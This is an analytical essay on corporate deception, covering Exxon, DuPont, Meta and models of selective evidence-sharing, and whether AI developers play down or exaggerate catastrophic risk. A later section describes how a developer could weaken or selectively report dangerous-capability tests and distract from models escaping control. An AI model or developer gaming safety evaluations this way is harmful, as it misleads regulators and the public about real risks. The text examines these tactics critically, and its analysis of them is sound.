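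In response to the 2017 study, ExxonMobil said that Supran and Oreskes had chosen the advertorials selectively. It also said they had blamed one company for the words of another, since most of the advertorials came from Mobil before the merger and most of the internal papers came from Exxon. The second complaint is more serious, because showing a gap between what a company said privately and publicly requires statements from the same company. Supran and Oreskes answered in 2020 that they had analysed every internal document the company had offered in its defence. They also extended their work to 1,448 advertisements, and concluded that Exxon and Mobil had each misled the public, both before and after they merged. This largely answers the complaint about selective advertorials, but it can't show whether the internal papers are typical, because only ExxonMobil knows what else is in its files.

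The company's scientists also published much of their work. Five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers, so Exxon didn't hide its findings from other scientists. But what specialists could read in journals differed from what everyone else read in newspapers. Two of the 2023 study's co-authors had given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, and Supran and colleagues received money from the Rockefeller Family Fund, which has supported campaigns against Exxon. However, the documents are public and anyone can repeat the calculations.

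It is harder to establish whether the executives lied. They may have sincerely trusted their own scientists less than the evidence warranted, as the directors do in Hormio's example of the oil company. Kuh (2026), in *Law and Climate Disinformation*, thinks it is clear that some fossil fuel companies promoted lies about the climate, but accepts that people can reasonably debate each company's motives and how far particular claims departed from what it knew. Kuh suggests "bullshit" as an alternative to "lie". By early 2026, at least eighteen lawsuits were seeking compensation from fossil fuel companies, and it was still unsettled whether the First Amendment protects what the companies said. In 2019 a New York judge cleared ExxonMobil of misleading investors about how it accounted for the future costs of climate regulation, a narrower question than whether it lied about the climate. No court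 has yet made findings about the oil industry comparable to those about tobacco.

### DuPont and the chemical in the water

The chemical company DuPont used PFOA, which it called C8, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. In 1981 its supplier, 3M, reported eye defects in the fetuses of rats given the chemical. DuPont checked the babies of women who had worked with C8 and found that two of about seven had defects of the eye or face. It moved women out of the exposed jobs but didn't report the births to the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1984 it found C8 in local tap water but didn't tell the people who drank it. For years afterwards it said C8 had no known ill effects on people at the levels it had detected.

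The papers came out because Wilbur Tennant, a farmer whose land lay next to a DuPont landfill, sued the company in 1999 over his dying cows. His lawyer, Robert Bilott, obtained DuPont's internal records through the court and sent the evidence to the government in 2001, about 20 years after the birth defects. In 2005 DuPont agreed, without admitting liability, to pay $16.5 million to settle claims that it had failed to report what it knew.

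As part of another settlement, three independent epidemiologists studied a community of about 69,000 people. By 2012 they had found a probable link between C8 and six conditions, including kidney and testicular cancer. They found no probable link with birth defects, so the most alarming evidence in DuPont's files may have been a coincidence.

That doesn't excuse DuPont's silence. Two cases in seven births were too few to prove anything but more than enough to justify a larger study, and outsiders couldn't ask for one because they didn't know about the births. Executives may have sincerely doubted that C8 caused the defects, and may even have been right. But they still misled the public by speaking of "no known" effects without mentioning the evidence that had worried them enough to move their own staff.

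### Meta's research on young users

Meta's research became public much faster, after about two years. In 2019, researchers at the company, then called Facebook, told colleagues on an internal slide that Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. Frances Haugen, a former employee, gave this and thousands of other pages to journalists and the authorities, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the finding in September 2021. Earlier that year, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had told Congress that using social apps to connect with others could benefit people's mental health.

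The finding was weaker than the headlines implied. It came from surveys that asked teenagers how they thought Instagram affected them, and their impressions of what causes their unhappiness can be wrong. The "one in three" also referred only to girls who already had body image issues. Meta pointed out that for most of the other problems in the survey, more of the girls who had them said Instagram helped than said it made things worse.

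Zuckerberg later testified that existing research had not shown that social media causes worse mental health in young people. In his Scientific American article *Google, X and Facebook Are Modern-Day Tobacco Companies*, David Robert Grimes likens this testimony to the tobacco industry's denials. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because scientists had reached a consensus on smoking by 1964, while a committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changed adolescents' health across the population.

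Court filings are more troubling for Meta. School districts, states and families have sued it and other platforms. A plaintiffs' brief made public in November 2025 described a 2020 Meta study, Project Mercury, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project without publishing the results. According to the brief, one employee worried that the company would look like tobacco firms that had done research, learned that cigarettes were bad and kept quiet. The plaintiffs also alleged that Meta later told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls.

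Meta said it stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the plaintiffs had quoted selectively. Both points have some merit, since people who expect to feel better without Facebook may report that they do, and a plaintiff's lawyers have reason to choose the most damaging passages. Academics had also already published a similar experiment with a similar result, so the finding was hardly secret. But if a flawed method was the only problem, Meta could have published the study with a warning or run a better one.

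In March 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, including by making misleading statements about the safety of its platforms, and set penalties of $375 million. The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their products since childhood. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts. The New Mexico verdict is more relevant to deception, because a company can be negligent without misleading anyone. But much of that case concerned sexual exploitation, so the verdict doesn't settle what Meta knew about mental health.

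### When industry doubt was partly honest

DuPont kept quiet about C8 but behaved differently over CFCs, the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine that would destroy part of the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, called the theory unproven but promised to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they threatened health.

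DuPont had good reasons for doubt then. Nobody had measured any loss of ozone, and the predictions depended on chemical reactions that scientists were still working out. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued use of CFCs would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone layer. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979, then fell to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A company that called the science unsettled in those years was accurate. The industry also paid for research by independent scientists, and some of their results supported the theory.

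DuPont still deserves some blame. Industry groups sponsored a US tour by the British scientist Richard Scorer, who ridiculed the ozone theory. DuPont fought regulation throughout, and around 1980, when new rules seemed less likely, it largely stopped looking for substitutes. A company that took its promise seriously would have had reason to keep looking, in case the evidence went against it.

In 1985, British scientists reported that the ozone above Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. The models had not predicted this, so the scientists who had warned about CFCs had also underestimated the danger. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986, and governments agreed the following year to halve production. Yet on 4 March 1988, DuPont's chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later, a panel organised by NASA reported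 that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, including the United States. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs.

The chairman's letter is the hardest part of this record to defend. Aircraft measurements in 1987 had already linked the Antarctic ozone losses to chlorine, and he seems to have demanded stronger proof as the evidence improved. But the company changed its position within three weeks of that letter and went further than the treaty required. The tobacco companies, by contrast, faced a consensus in 1964 and continued to deny it for decades.

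DuPont also had less to lose. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and it was well placed to supply the more expensive substitutes that a ban would create a market for. Its change of mind may therefore owe as much to commercial calculation as to honesty. Its doubt was probably mostly sincere in the 1970s and less so by early 1988. This judgement is tentative because lawsuits have opened company files on tobacco and C8, but not DuPont's files on CFCs. Historians have found no memo in which DuPont's executives privately accepted that CFCs damage the ozone layer while denying it in public, but they have seen far fewer of the papers.

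### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

We know about these cases only because the companies were caught, so they are a biased sample. Henricksen also discusses opioids, sugar and leaded petrol, and the European Environment Agency observes that other industries appear to use the tobacco companies' tactics. These examples show that companies in many industries can deceive the public, but not how often they do. The sample leaves out companies that deceived people successfully and most of those that disputed a danger and turned out to be right. In 1977 US regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Its manufacturers objected that this didn't show a danger to people, and in 2000 the government removed it from its list of suspected carcinogens. The manufacturers must have looked much like the tobacco companies to outsiders, but few people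 remember this as a case of industry doubt.

Applying Bayes' rule requires comparing how likely a given behaviour is from a deceptive company and from an honest one, and a history of scandals contains almost no information about honest companies. These cases are more useful for learning where evidence tends to turn up, such as court records, leaks and comparisons between internal forecasts and advertisements.

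The harms were also easier to measure than an AI catastrophe. Researchers could count lung cancers among smokers, test blood for C8 and measure the ozone over Antarctica. Exxon's situation was the closest to an AI developer's, because in 1977 its scientists were predicting damage that had mostly not happened yet. But they had well-understood physics and temperature records, and Supran and colleagues later checked Exxon's forecasts against four decades of warming. Nobody can yet check a forecast of an AI catastrophe that way. If a developer puts the risk at 10% and nothing happens, the estimate may still have been reasonable.

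An investigator would therefore have to show that the developer's public statements differed from its private beliefs, without being able to show which were right. This is possible because Kloepfer's letter would be revealing even to someone who knew nothing about cancer. But it requires internal records, and it is harder when staff disagree. A company whose experts put a risk anywhere between 0.1% and 30% has no shared conclusion to hide, whereas Philip Morris's scientists agreed about smoking.

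Another problem is that companies' secrets can take decades to emerge. The tobacco industry's took about 40 years, Exxon's 38 and DuPont's 20, and people continued to be harmed in the meantime. Meta's took about two years because an employee copied the files. If an AI system caused a catastrophe, there might be no later trial to make the developer's emails public.

The largest difference is that none of these industries warned the public that its own product might cause a catastrophe. The tobacco companies told smokers not to worry, and Exxon's executives played down the warming that its scientists expected. Several AI companies have said their technology could lead to human extinction, and Anthropic has put a similar warning in its share prospectus. The historical cases offer little help in deciding whether such a warning is sincere, exaggerated to impress investors or meant to influence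 regulation. They are more relevant when the same company says its latest model is safe, because it is then reassuring people about a product it wants to sell.

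## How true findings can be selected to mislead

A company can reassure people about its product without lying or paying for bad research. Honest studies of a hard question give mixed results, so some will favour the company by chance, and it can pass those on and ignore the rest. In 1954, for example, the tobacco industry's research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised the research that favoured the industry.

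*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) uses a computer model to study how well this works. It distinguishes selective sharing, in which a company spreads other people's genuine findings only when they favour its side, from biased production, in which it funds its own studies and publishes only the favourable ones. Historians can't easily separate the effect of either method from other things that kept people smoking, such as habit and the industry's political donations, but researchers can remove the company from a model and see what changes.

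### Scientists, policymakers and a propagandist

The scientists in the model choose between two options, such as an old medical treatment and a new one. Everyone knows that option A works half the time. Option B's success rate is either slightly higher, at 0.5 + e, or slightly lower, at 0.5 − e. B is in fact better, but nobody knows this.

Each scientist starts with a random degree of belief that B is better. In every round, those who favour B try it a fixed number of times, while those who favour A use A, which produces no new evidence about B. All the scientists then use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs, based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with. A simulation ends when every scientist favours A or when every scientist is more than 99% sure of B.

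Policymakers run no experiments. They start out sceptical, giving B less than a 50% chance of being better than A, and update their beliefs by the same rule as the scientists, using what they hear from some of them. The propagandist, who wants policymakers to stick with A, sees every scientist's results and sends them only those in which B did badly. The propagandist doesn't fabricate results or influence the scientists.

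Weatherall and colleagues ran the model about 1,000 times for each combination of settings and looked at the runs in which the scientists discovered the truth. Without a propagandist, the policymakers' beliefs lagged only slightly behind the scientists'. With one, the policymakers often became nearly certain that A was better, even though every study they had seen was genuine.

### Ten accurate studies that point the wrong way

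Suppose e is 0.1, so B really works 60% of the time and the rival hypothesis is that it works 40% of the time. Each study has ten trials. The average study has six successes, but by chance about 17% of studies have four or fewer.

A success is 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, times as probable if B's rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 40%. A failure is 1.5 times as probable the other way round, so each failure cancels one success. For a study with k successes in n trials, this leaves a likelihood ratio of

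(0.6/0.4)^(2k−n)

where 2k − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. A study with four successes in ten trials has a ratio of 1.5^(−2), or about 0.44, which is only mild evidence against B. But ten such studies have a combined ratio of 1.5^(−20), or about 1 in 3,300. Someone who sees only these ten, and who began by giving B an even chance, should now give it about 0.03%.

It would take about 90 ten-trial studies to produce ten with exactly four successes. Together, the 90 would contain about 540 successes in 900 trials, and someone who saw them all would put the odds that B is better at about 5 × 10^31 to 1. The person who saw only the ten studies with four successes reasoned just as well, but from a biased sample.

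### When policymakers are easier to fool

Most policymakers hear from some scientists directly as well as from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues describe the result as a tug of war, in which a policymaker's average belief changes from one round to the next by

B(t+1) = Y_P × Y_S × B(t)

Here B(t) is the policymaker's belief in the truth at round t. Y_S, the scientists' effect, is always above 1, and Y_P, the propagandist's effect, is always below 1. The policymaker moves towards the truth if their product, Y_S × Y_P, is above 1.

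In the ten-trial studies, a scientist whom the policymaker hears directly reports, on average, two more successes than failures. The propagandist can use only about 17% of studies, and these average 2.8 more failures than successes. With 20 scientists all testing B, the propagandist therefore supplies about 9.4 surplus failures per round. A policymaker who listens to five scientists hears ten surplus successes, which outweigh those failures, and slowly approaches the truth, but one who listens to four hears only eight and drifts away from it.

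If the community grows to 50 scientists and the policymaker still listens to five, the propagandist's contribution rises to about 23.5 surplus failures, so the additional research leaves the policymaker worse informed. The simulations often had the same result, because a larger community produces more misleading studies for the propagandist to find. Policymakers did better when they consulted a larger share of the scientists.

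Larger studies also helped the policymakers. If each study in the example had 100 trials instead of ten, fewer than 2% would have more failures than successes. In the simulations, when studies were large enough, the propagandist had almost nothing to share. Splitting a fixed number of trials into more, smaller studies left policymakers increasingly confused when the propagandist was present, but did no harm otherwise. However, when B is only very slightly better than A, larger studies can produce misleading results more often, because fewer of them end in a tie.

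A longer scientific debate can make scientists more accurate but the public less so. Earlier work with similar models found that scientists who are slow to agree are less likely to settle on the wrong answer. But when the propagandist is swaying the public more than the scientists are, a long debate provides more rounds of misleading results to share.

One weakness of the model is that policymakers count the same study twice if they hear of it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When Weatherall and colleagues removed this double counting, the propagandist became less effective, particularly against policymakers who consulted many scientists, but the overall pattern remained.

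They also replaced the propagandist with a well-meaning journalist who reports one study on each side in every round. Policymakers who relied on this journalist still moved towards the truth, because the average study in favour of B is stronger than the average study against it. But they moved much more slowly than policymakers who saw all the evidence, and often more slowly than those who saw two studies chosen at random.

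### When a company runs its own studies

In the version of the model with biased production, the propagandist runs its own studies of B, using the same methods as the scientists, and publishes only those in which B did badly. A larger scientific community always helps policymakers in this version, because the propagandist no longer uses the scientists' results.

The propagandist misleads most effectively by running many tiny studies. If it had enough money for 1,000 trials of option B, which works 60% of the time, one large study would almost certainly favour B, leaving the propagandist nothing to publish. A thousand studies of one trial each would produce about 400 failures, and if the propagandist published only those, B would seem never to have worked. Readers would not accept a study with one patient, so in practice a company would choose the smallest study that people still take seriously.

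Weatherall and colleagues conclude that selective sharing is often the better strategy, especially when there are many scientists and the question is difficult. In the worked example, a company would have to pay for about six studies to get one it could use, and readers might dismiss that study because the company funded it. A community of 60 scientists would produce about ten usable studies per round at no cost to the company, all by independent researchers.

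In both versions, misleading results never run out. Schöppl (2025), in *Industry Influencing Collective Scientific Reasoning*, modelled a case in which they do. Thirty scientists look for nine pieces of evidence and tell one another what they find, but a quarter report only the pieces that happen to mislead. This roughly doubled the group's average error for much of the simulation. The error then shrank as the other evidence came out, though after 100 steps it was still higher than in a group without industry influence. So the group's beliefs may become accurate in the long run if the evidence is limited and all of it eventually becomes public, but officials who had to decide early would still have relied on the wrong belief.

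### Funding the right researchers

A company can also influence what research exists without hiding any results. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how a company can do this by funding researchers whose methods already tend to produce results it likes.

One example is a group of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, cardiologists disagreed about how to test whether these drugs prevented heart attacks. A team at Harvard University counted deaths, which took years and cost a lot. Others, including Joel Morganroth, measured whether irregular heartbeats became less frequent, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker test. When one of these researchers noticed potentially deadly side effects and began to investigate more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts.

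The researchers who kept their funding published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The quicker test became standard, even among scientists who took no money from industry. In 1989, a large trial that counted deaths found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. By then the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

Holman and Bruner argue that the companies didn't need to corrupt anyone. Morganroth had favoured the quicker test before he worked with them, and some industry-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the danger. Checking each scientist's honesty would not have revealed the problem.

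They tested this explanation in a simulation of 20 researchers comparing a drug with no treatment. The drug was in fact slightly worse, but some researchers used methods that made it look more effective than it was. Industry funded these researchers, which let them run more trials and train more of the newcomers. Even modest funding made the community less likely to discover the truth, but funding had no such effect when everyone used the same method. Industrial selection therefore relies on honest disagreement about methods.

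Public funding made matters worse when the agency gave grants to the most productive researchers, because industry money had helped the company's favourites become productive. The community did much better when the agency ignored industry-funded trials when deciding whom to fund. The simulation unrealistically assumes that the company knows exactly how far each researcher's method favours the drug. A real company would have to guess this from the researcher's earlier work.

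### Changing the subject

In industrial distraction, a company promotes research on other causes of a harm to draw attention away from its own product. The main example in *Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) is Coca-Cola, which funded and publicised research on how exercise affects weight. Like the sugar industry's studies of fat, much of this research may have been sound, but it encouraged people to blame obesity on inactivity instead of sugary drinks.

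O'Connor and Freeborn show that even a perfectly rational person can react this way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60% chance that sugary drinks lead to obesity and a 40% chance that inactivity does. If they learn that obesity has risen, they should raise these figures to about 77% and 52% under the paper's assumptions, because either cause would help to explain the rise. If new research then proves that inactivity leads to obesity, they should lower the figure for sugary drinks to about 63%, because there is less need for a second explanation of the rise. This effect is known as explaining away.

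One might object that people who learn something true about exercise are better informed than before. O'Connor and Freeborn reply that the company chooses which truths people hear, so they learn a lot about other causes and too little about its product. This reply is good if people rarely see the evidence on sugar, but weaker if they see plenty of evidence on both sugar and exercise.

A company can also distract people with the side effects of a policy it opposes. For example, US politicians backed by oil and gas interests have blamed offshore wind turbines for the deaths of whales. They can cite accurate research, because scientists do have real concerns about how turbines affect whales. A company can also promote a supposed remedy, as tobacco companies did with cigarette filters, but this usually requires false or premature claims, because a remedy that worked would solve the problem.

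### Would a suspicious audience be fooled?

The main objection to the model of Weatherall and colleagues is that its policymakers treat the propagandist's studies as if they were a random sample, whereas real officials know that companies choose their evidence.

Suspicion can reverse the conclusion a policymaker draws. Suppose the policymaker who saw ten studies with four successes each knows that the propagandist passes on all the studies with four successes or fewer, and only those, but doesn't know how many studies exist. Four successes is then the best result a study passed on could have. Studies with exactly four would make up about 67% of the unfavourable ones if B's success rate were 60%, but only about 40% if it were 40%. Each study therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 in favour of B. Together, the ten studies should make this policymaker about 99.5% sure that B is better,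 even though they convinced a trusting policymaker that it was worse.

Few people know a propagandist's filter so precisely. Weatherall and colleagues accept that policymakers could allow for filtering, but point out that propagandists often are, or pretend to be, respectable scientists. They also warn that some sensible-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can leave a community permanently divided. *How Knowledge Brokers Shape the Evidence-Based Policy Landscape* (Rubin, Heesen and colleagues, 2025) models officials with a cruder defence, who ignore any report too far from what they expected. That would do little against this propagandist, because four successes in ten is unremarkable and the officials already expected B to do badly.

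Economists have a more general answer, which doesn't require the audience to know how the findings were selected. *Good news and bad news* (Milgrom, 1981) argued that buyers will assume any information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Sanford Grossman reached the same conclusion independently that year. This is called the unravelling argument, because one firm after another can no longer safely stay silent.

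Suppose ten firms sell products with measured risks of 1, 2, 3, up to 10. Each firm knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. The public knows every firm has a figure, and assumes a silent firm has the average risk of all silent firms. A firm discloses its figure if doing so makes it look safer than staying silent would.

| Firms still silent | Risk the public assumes | Firms that then disclose |
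|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 5.5 | 1 to 5 |
| 6 to 10 | 8 | 6 and 7 |
| 8 to 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 9 and 10 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 10 | 10 | None |

The last firm gains nothing from silence, since everyone can work out that its risk is 10. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the process one firm at a time, starting with the firm that has the best news, but the outcome is the same. If real markets worked like this, the public could learn every firm's risk without inspecting any of them.

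### What makes silence safe again

The argument requires firms to tell the truth when they do speak. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* notes that the argument relies on fraud laws strong enough to ensure this. Otherwise the firm with a risk of 10 could claim a risk of 1.

It also breaks down if the public can't be sure that a firm ran the test. Suppose there are also ten firms that never measured their risk, and that their average risk is also 5.5. They stay silent because they have nothing to disclose. The tested firms with risks of 1 to 6 still disclose, but those with risks of 7 to 10 can now stay silent and be mistaken for untested firms. The 14 silent firms have an average risk of about 6.4, which is what the public would assume for each of them. The firm with a risk of 7 would therefore look worse if it disclosed its result, and the firm with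 a risk of 10 looks safer than it is.

Legitimate secrecy has the same effect. Suppose the ten extra firms did measure their risk but can't publish the results because the details would help attackers. The calculation doesn't change, and the four firms with bad results can claim the same reason for their silence. The public would be right not to assume the worst about any particular silent firm, which protects the four with bad results.

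Finally, people must treat a firm's silence as a bad sign. If they assume that a silent firm has the average risk of 5.5, all the firms with risks of 6 to 10 will keep quiet, although their true average is 8. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found this kind of trust in a laboratory game. Players with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable. Many of the players who had to guess the information were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. Those who withheld information mostly predicted this lack of suspicion correctly.

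Someone who keeps buying disappointing products can learn to distrust a seller who discloses little, but nobody gets repeated feedback about catastrophes. Even customers who draw the right conclusion from a developer's silence may keep paying for its AI model. A company that uses the model to write software, for example, bears very little of the risk that the same model will help someone else make a weapon.

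### Where an AI developer could select

None of these researchers studied AI developers. Their results can be used to identify where a developer could select evidence, but they do not show that any developer does so.

A developer chooses which dangerous abilities to test for and how hard its testers try to get the model to display them. Like a small study, a brief test with little effort can easily miss an ability that the model has. A developer could also run the same test in several ways and report only the version in which the model failed. The method matters as much as the effort. A written quiz about viruses is much quicker than a trial of whether the model helps people with laboratory work, but it could mislead in either direction. For example, a model might know the answers and still be of little help.

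Outsiders have almost no results of their own to compare with a company's published results on a model it hasn't released. In terms of the tug of war, policymakers are listening to hardly any independent scientists. Once the model is on sale, there may be hundreds of outside studies, which the developer can share selectively at little expense. A developer could also fund outside researchers whose methods usually find little danger. This kind of industrial selection requires disagreement about methods, and AI safety researchers disagree about how to measure risk.

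A developer could distract the public by talking mostly about terrorists and hostile states, which are real dangers, and saying little about its own models escaping control or its own leaders misusing them. It could also emphasise safeguards that it hasn't finished developing, or warn that regulation would help a rival country. Each of these points might be sincere and correct, so to recognise the distraction, an outsider would have to look at what the developer leaves out over many statements. A developer that wanted to seem powerful could instead exaggerate the danger by publicising its most alarming test results and omitting the tasks its model failed.

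The public can't rely on unravelling to correct this, because AI developers have the excuses for silence that the ten firms lacked. Some test results would help attackers, so redactions in a risk report are hard to interpret. Outsiders also rarely know all the tests a company ran. A developer could remove much of that uncertainty by publishing a list of planned tests before testing begins and later marking each one as published, withheld or never run. A missing result would then count against the company unless it could show an independent reviewer a good reason for withholding it.

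## Whether developers gain by playing down or exaggerating the risk

A developer that can select its evidence may have no reason to do so. Among critics who think developers do have a reason, some expect AI companies to play the danger down, as tobacco companies did. Others accuse them of exaggerating it, because a product that might end civilisation sounds impressive. Both groups infer what a company probably does from what it would gain.

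### The argument that developers play the risk down

This argument has four premises:

1. Developers know more than the public about how dangerous their systems are.
2. They make more money if people think the risk is low.
3. They have the means to change what people think.
4. If they mislead people, exposure is unlikely or cheap.

A developer that cared only about profit would then play the risk down. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, describes two papers on this danger that the institute's director, Seth Baum, published in 2018, four years before ChatGPT. Baum warned that companies might deliberately spread doubt about superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans) to avoid regulation, and that researchers might do the same to protect their funding.

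In 2018 Baum saw only hints that companies were promoting doubt about the risk. Sceptics weren't running advertising campaigns, and much of the debate took place in academic journals. But Baum expected such doubt to be unusually persuasive if companies did promote it. The people who build the technology are also the ones who understand it best, as if tobacco growers were the main experts on cancer. No experiment can settle the question before a dangerous system exists. Many computer scientists were also sceptical because their field had lost funding in earlier decades after promising too much, so a company could quote them without paying them.

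Developers know more than the public about their own models. But they may have no firm estimate of the probability of a catastrophe, and a company can't conceal a belief it doesn't hold. The premise about knowledge is therefore more convincing for specific facts, such as a failed test or a near miss, than for the overall risk.

Developers can gain financially from playing down risk, because regulators who think a model is safe are less likely to restrict it and customers who think so are more likely to buy it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) values OpenAI and Anthropic at close to $1 trillion each. Baum observed in 2018 that industries have generally spread doubt when regulation threatened their profits, and with this much money at stake, the temptation has probably grown since then. On the other hand, a company selling shares has legal reasons to list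 every danger. Unlike tobacco executives, AI executives could also die along with everyone else if humans lost control of their product. Those who believe in this danger have a reason to prevent it, but not necessarily to talk about it, especially if they think a rival would build the same system anyway.

The premise about exposure depends on how quickly the truth comes out. Suppose a misleading reassurance is worth $100 million to a developer, which would lose $1 billion if someone exposed it. For a company that considers only money, deception pays if

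gain > probability of exposure × cost of exposure

which here means a chance of exposure below 10%. Delay makes deception more attractive. The tobacco industry's secrets lasted about 40 years, and a company that earns 8% a year on its money needs to set aside only about $46 million today to pay $1 billion in 40 years. Deception would then pay even if exposure were certain. If the truth came out after two years, as it did at Meta, the company would need to set aside about $857 million, and deception would pay only if the chance of exposure were below about 12%. These figures are invented, and they leave out the staff and customers a company might lose. But they explain why faster outside checks could deter a company even if the penalty stayed the same.

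### Evidence about the means

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to benefit itself at the public's expense. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies influence the governments that regulate them, including lobbying, political donations, funding research, retaliating against whistleblowers and playing down harms. The researchers searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common justification, which appeared in 16 of the articles, was that regulation stifles innovation.

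The total of 249 instances is less informative than it looks because of how the articles were chosen. Twenty-five came from a collection that the researchers had built up while discussing corporate capture, and unsurprisingly all 25 contained instances of it. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits, and 11 of these contained none. The collection averaged 3.2 instances per article, compared with 2.3 for the Reuters reports. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the collection and 3% of the Reuters reports.

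Judging what counts as a mechanism was also difficult. Two researchers read each article separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled the differences by discussion, but another pair of readers might have reached a different total. Many of the instances involve privacy, copyright, competition or labour law and have little to do with catastrophe.

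Birhane and colleagues say their study is descriptive and don't claim to measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has. The study is good evidence that companies have many ways to influence the debate, but weak evidence that they use them to hide a catastrophic risk. Its list of these methods also includes "hyping technologies", or making unsupported claims about what AI can do, so critics who think that companies exaggerate could cite the same study.

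Companies can also influence the public through the press. In one analysis that Birhane and colleagues cite, representatives of technology companies supplied 67% of the quotations in *The New York Times*'s coverage of AI, and civil society groups supplied 6%. Baum pointed out that some AI developers also own the search engines and social networks where people look for information, an advantage that tobacco companies never had.

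### Political spending on both sides

The AI industry spent heavily on the US elections of November 2026. According to the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for limits on such spending, AI developers and a few wealthy individuals gave more than $180 million to groups affiliated with the industry. Some of these groups were super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they act independently of the candidates. Others were non-profits that don't have to name their donors.

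The donors took opposite sides on regulation. According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, OpenAI's president and investors in the company funded Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, writes that the network aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. Stan calls the network "backed by OpenAI", but a donation from a company's president isn't the same as one from the company.

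A rival network, Public First, supports tighter regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) reported in July that Anthropic was giving $20 million to an associated non-profit, Public First Action, on top of $20 million in February. Sledge notes that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the donated money on elections. The same month, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to persuade conservatives to support AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

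The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against one New York candidate, Alex Bores. They then became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, and campaign finance observers thought the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) put the total for cryptocurrency and AI super PACs at $250 million, and found that most of what they spent on competitive races had backed losing candidates. The AI groups' largest bet of the general election lost in South Carolina, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

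These defeats weaken the premise that developers can change what people think, at least through campaign money. But the donors may have wanted to influence legislators more than voters. A politician who has watched a network spend millions against a colleague may drop a bill even if the colleague wins.

The donations are also poor evidence about honesty. People who pay to block state rules may think catastrophe is unlikely, or they may think it likely and expect the rules to do no good. Anthropic's $40 million fits a company that believes its own warnings, because the rules it supports would bind Anthropic too, but a company that expected regulation to hurt its rivals more than itself might spend the same amount.

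### The argument that developers exaggerate

This argument also has four premises:

1. Talk of catastrophe makes a product sound powerful, which attracts customers.
2. It attracts investors for the same reason.
3. It encourages rules that burden a company's rivals more than the company itself.
4. It draws attention away from the harm that AI is already doing.

Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with tobacco companies in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decision-making. Tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, Kayser-Bril argues, respond to evidence of present harm by talking about far worse harm in the future. On this account, even the nuclear industry never tried this and always played down the danger of its reactors.

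Kayser-Bril's argument relies mainly on timing. In March 2023, Elon Musk and other executives signed a letter calling for a pause on new language models, but none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, a law aimed at problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a warning about extinction. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating that warning and praising voluntary rules that the companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the executives planned this at a secret meeting and thinks they more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

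Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who runs an AI education company, argues in the letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (2026) that big AI companies call AI dangerous partly to block open-source projects, which give their software away and compete with paid products. Ng's precedent is the oil companies that spent years spreading fear of nuclear power. They did exaggerate a danger, but it was the danger of someone else's product, while AI companies are warning about their own. Ng also exempts anyone who sincerely fears extinction, so the accusation covers only companies that don't believe their own warnings, and Ng offers no way to identify them.

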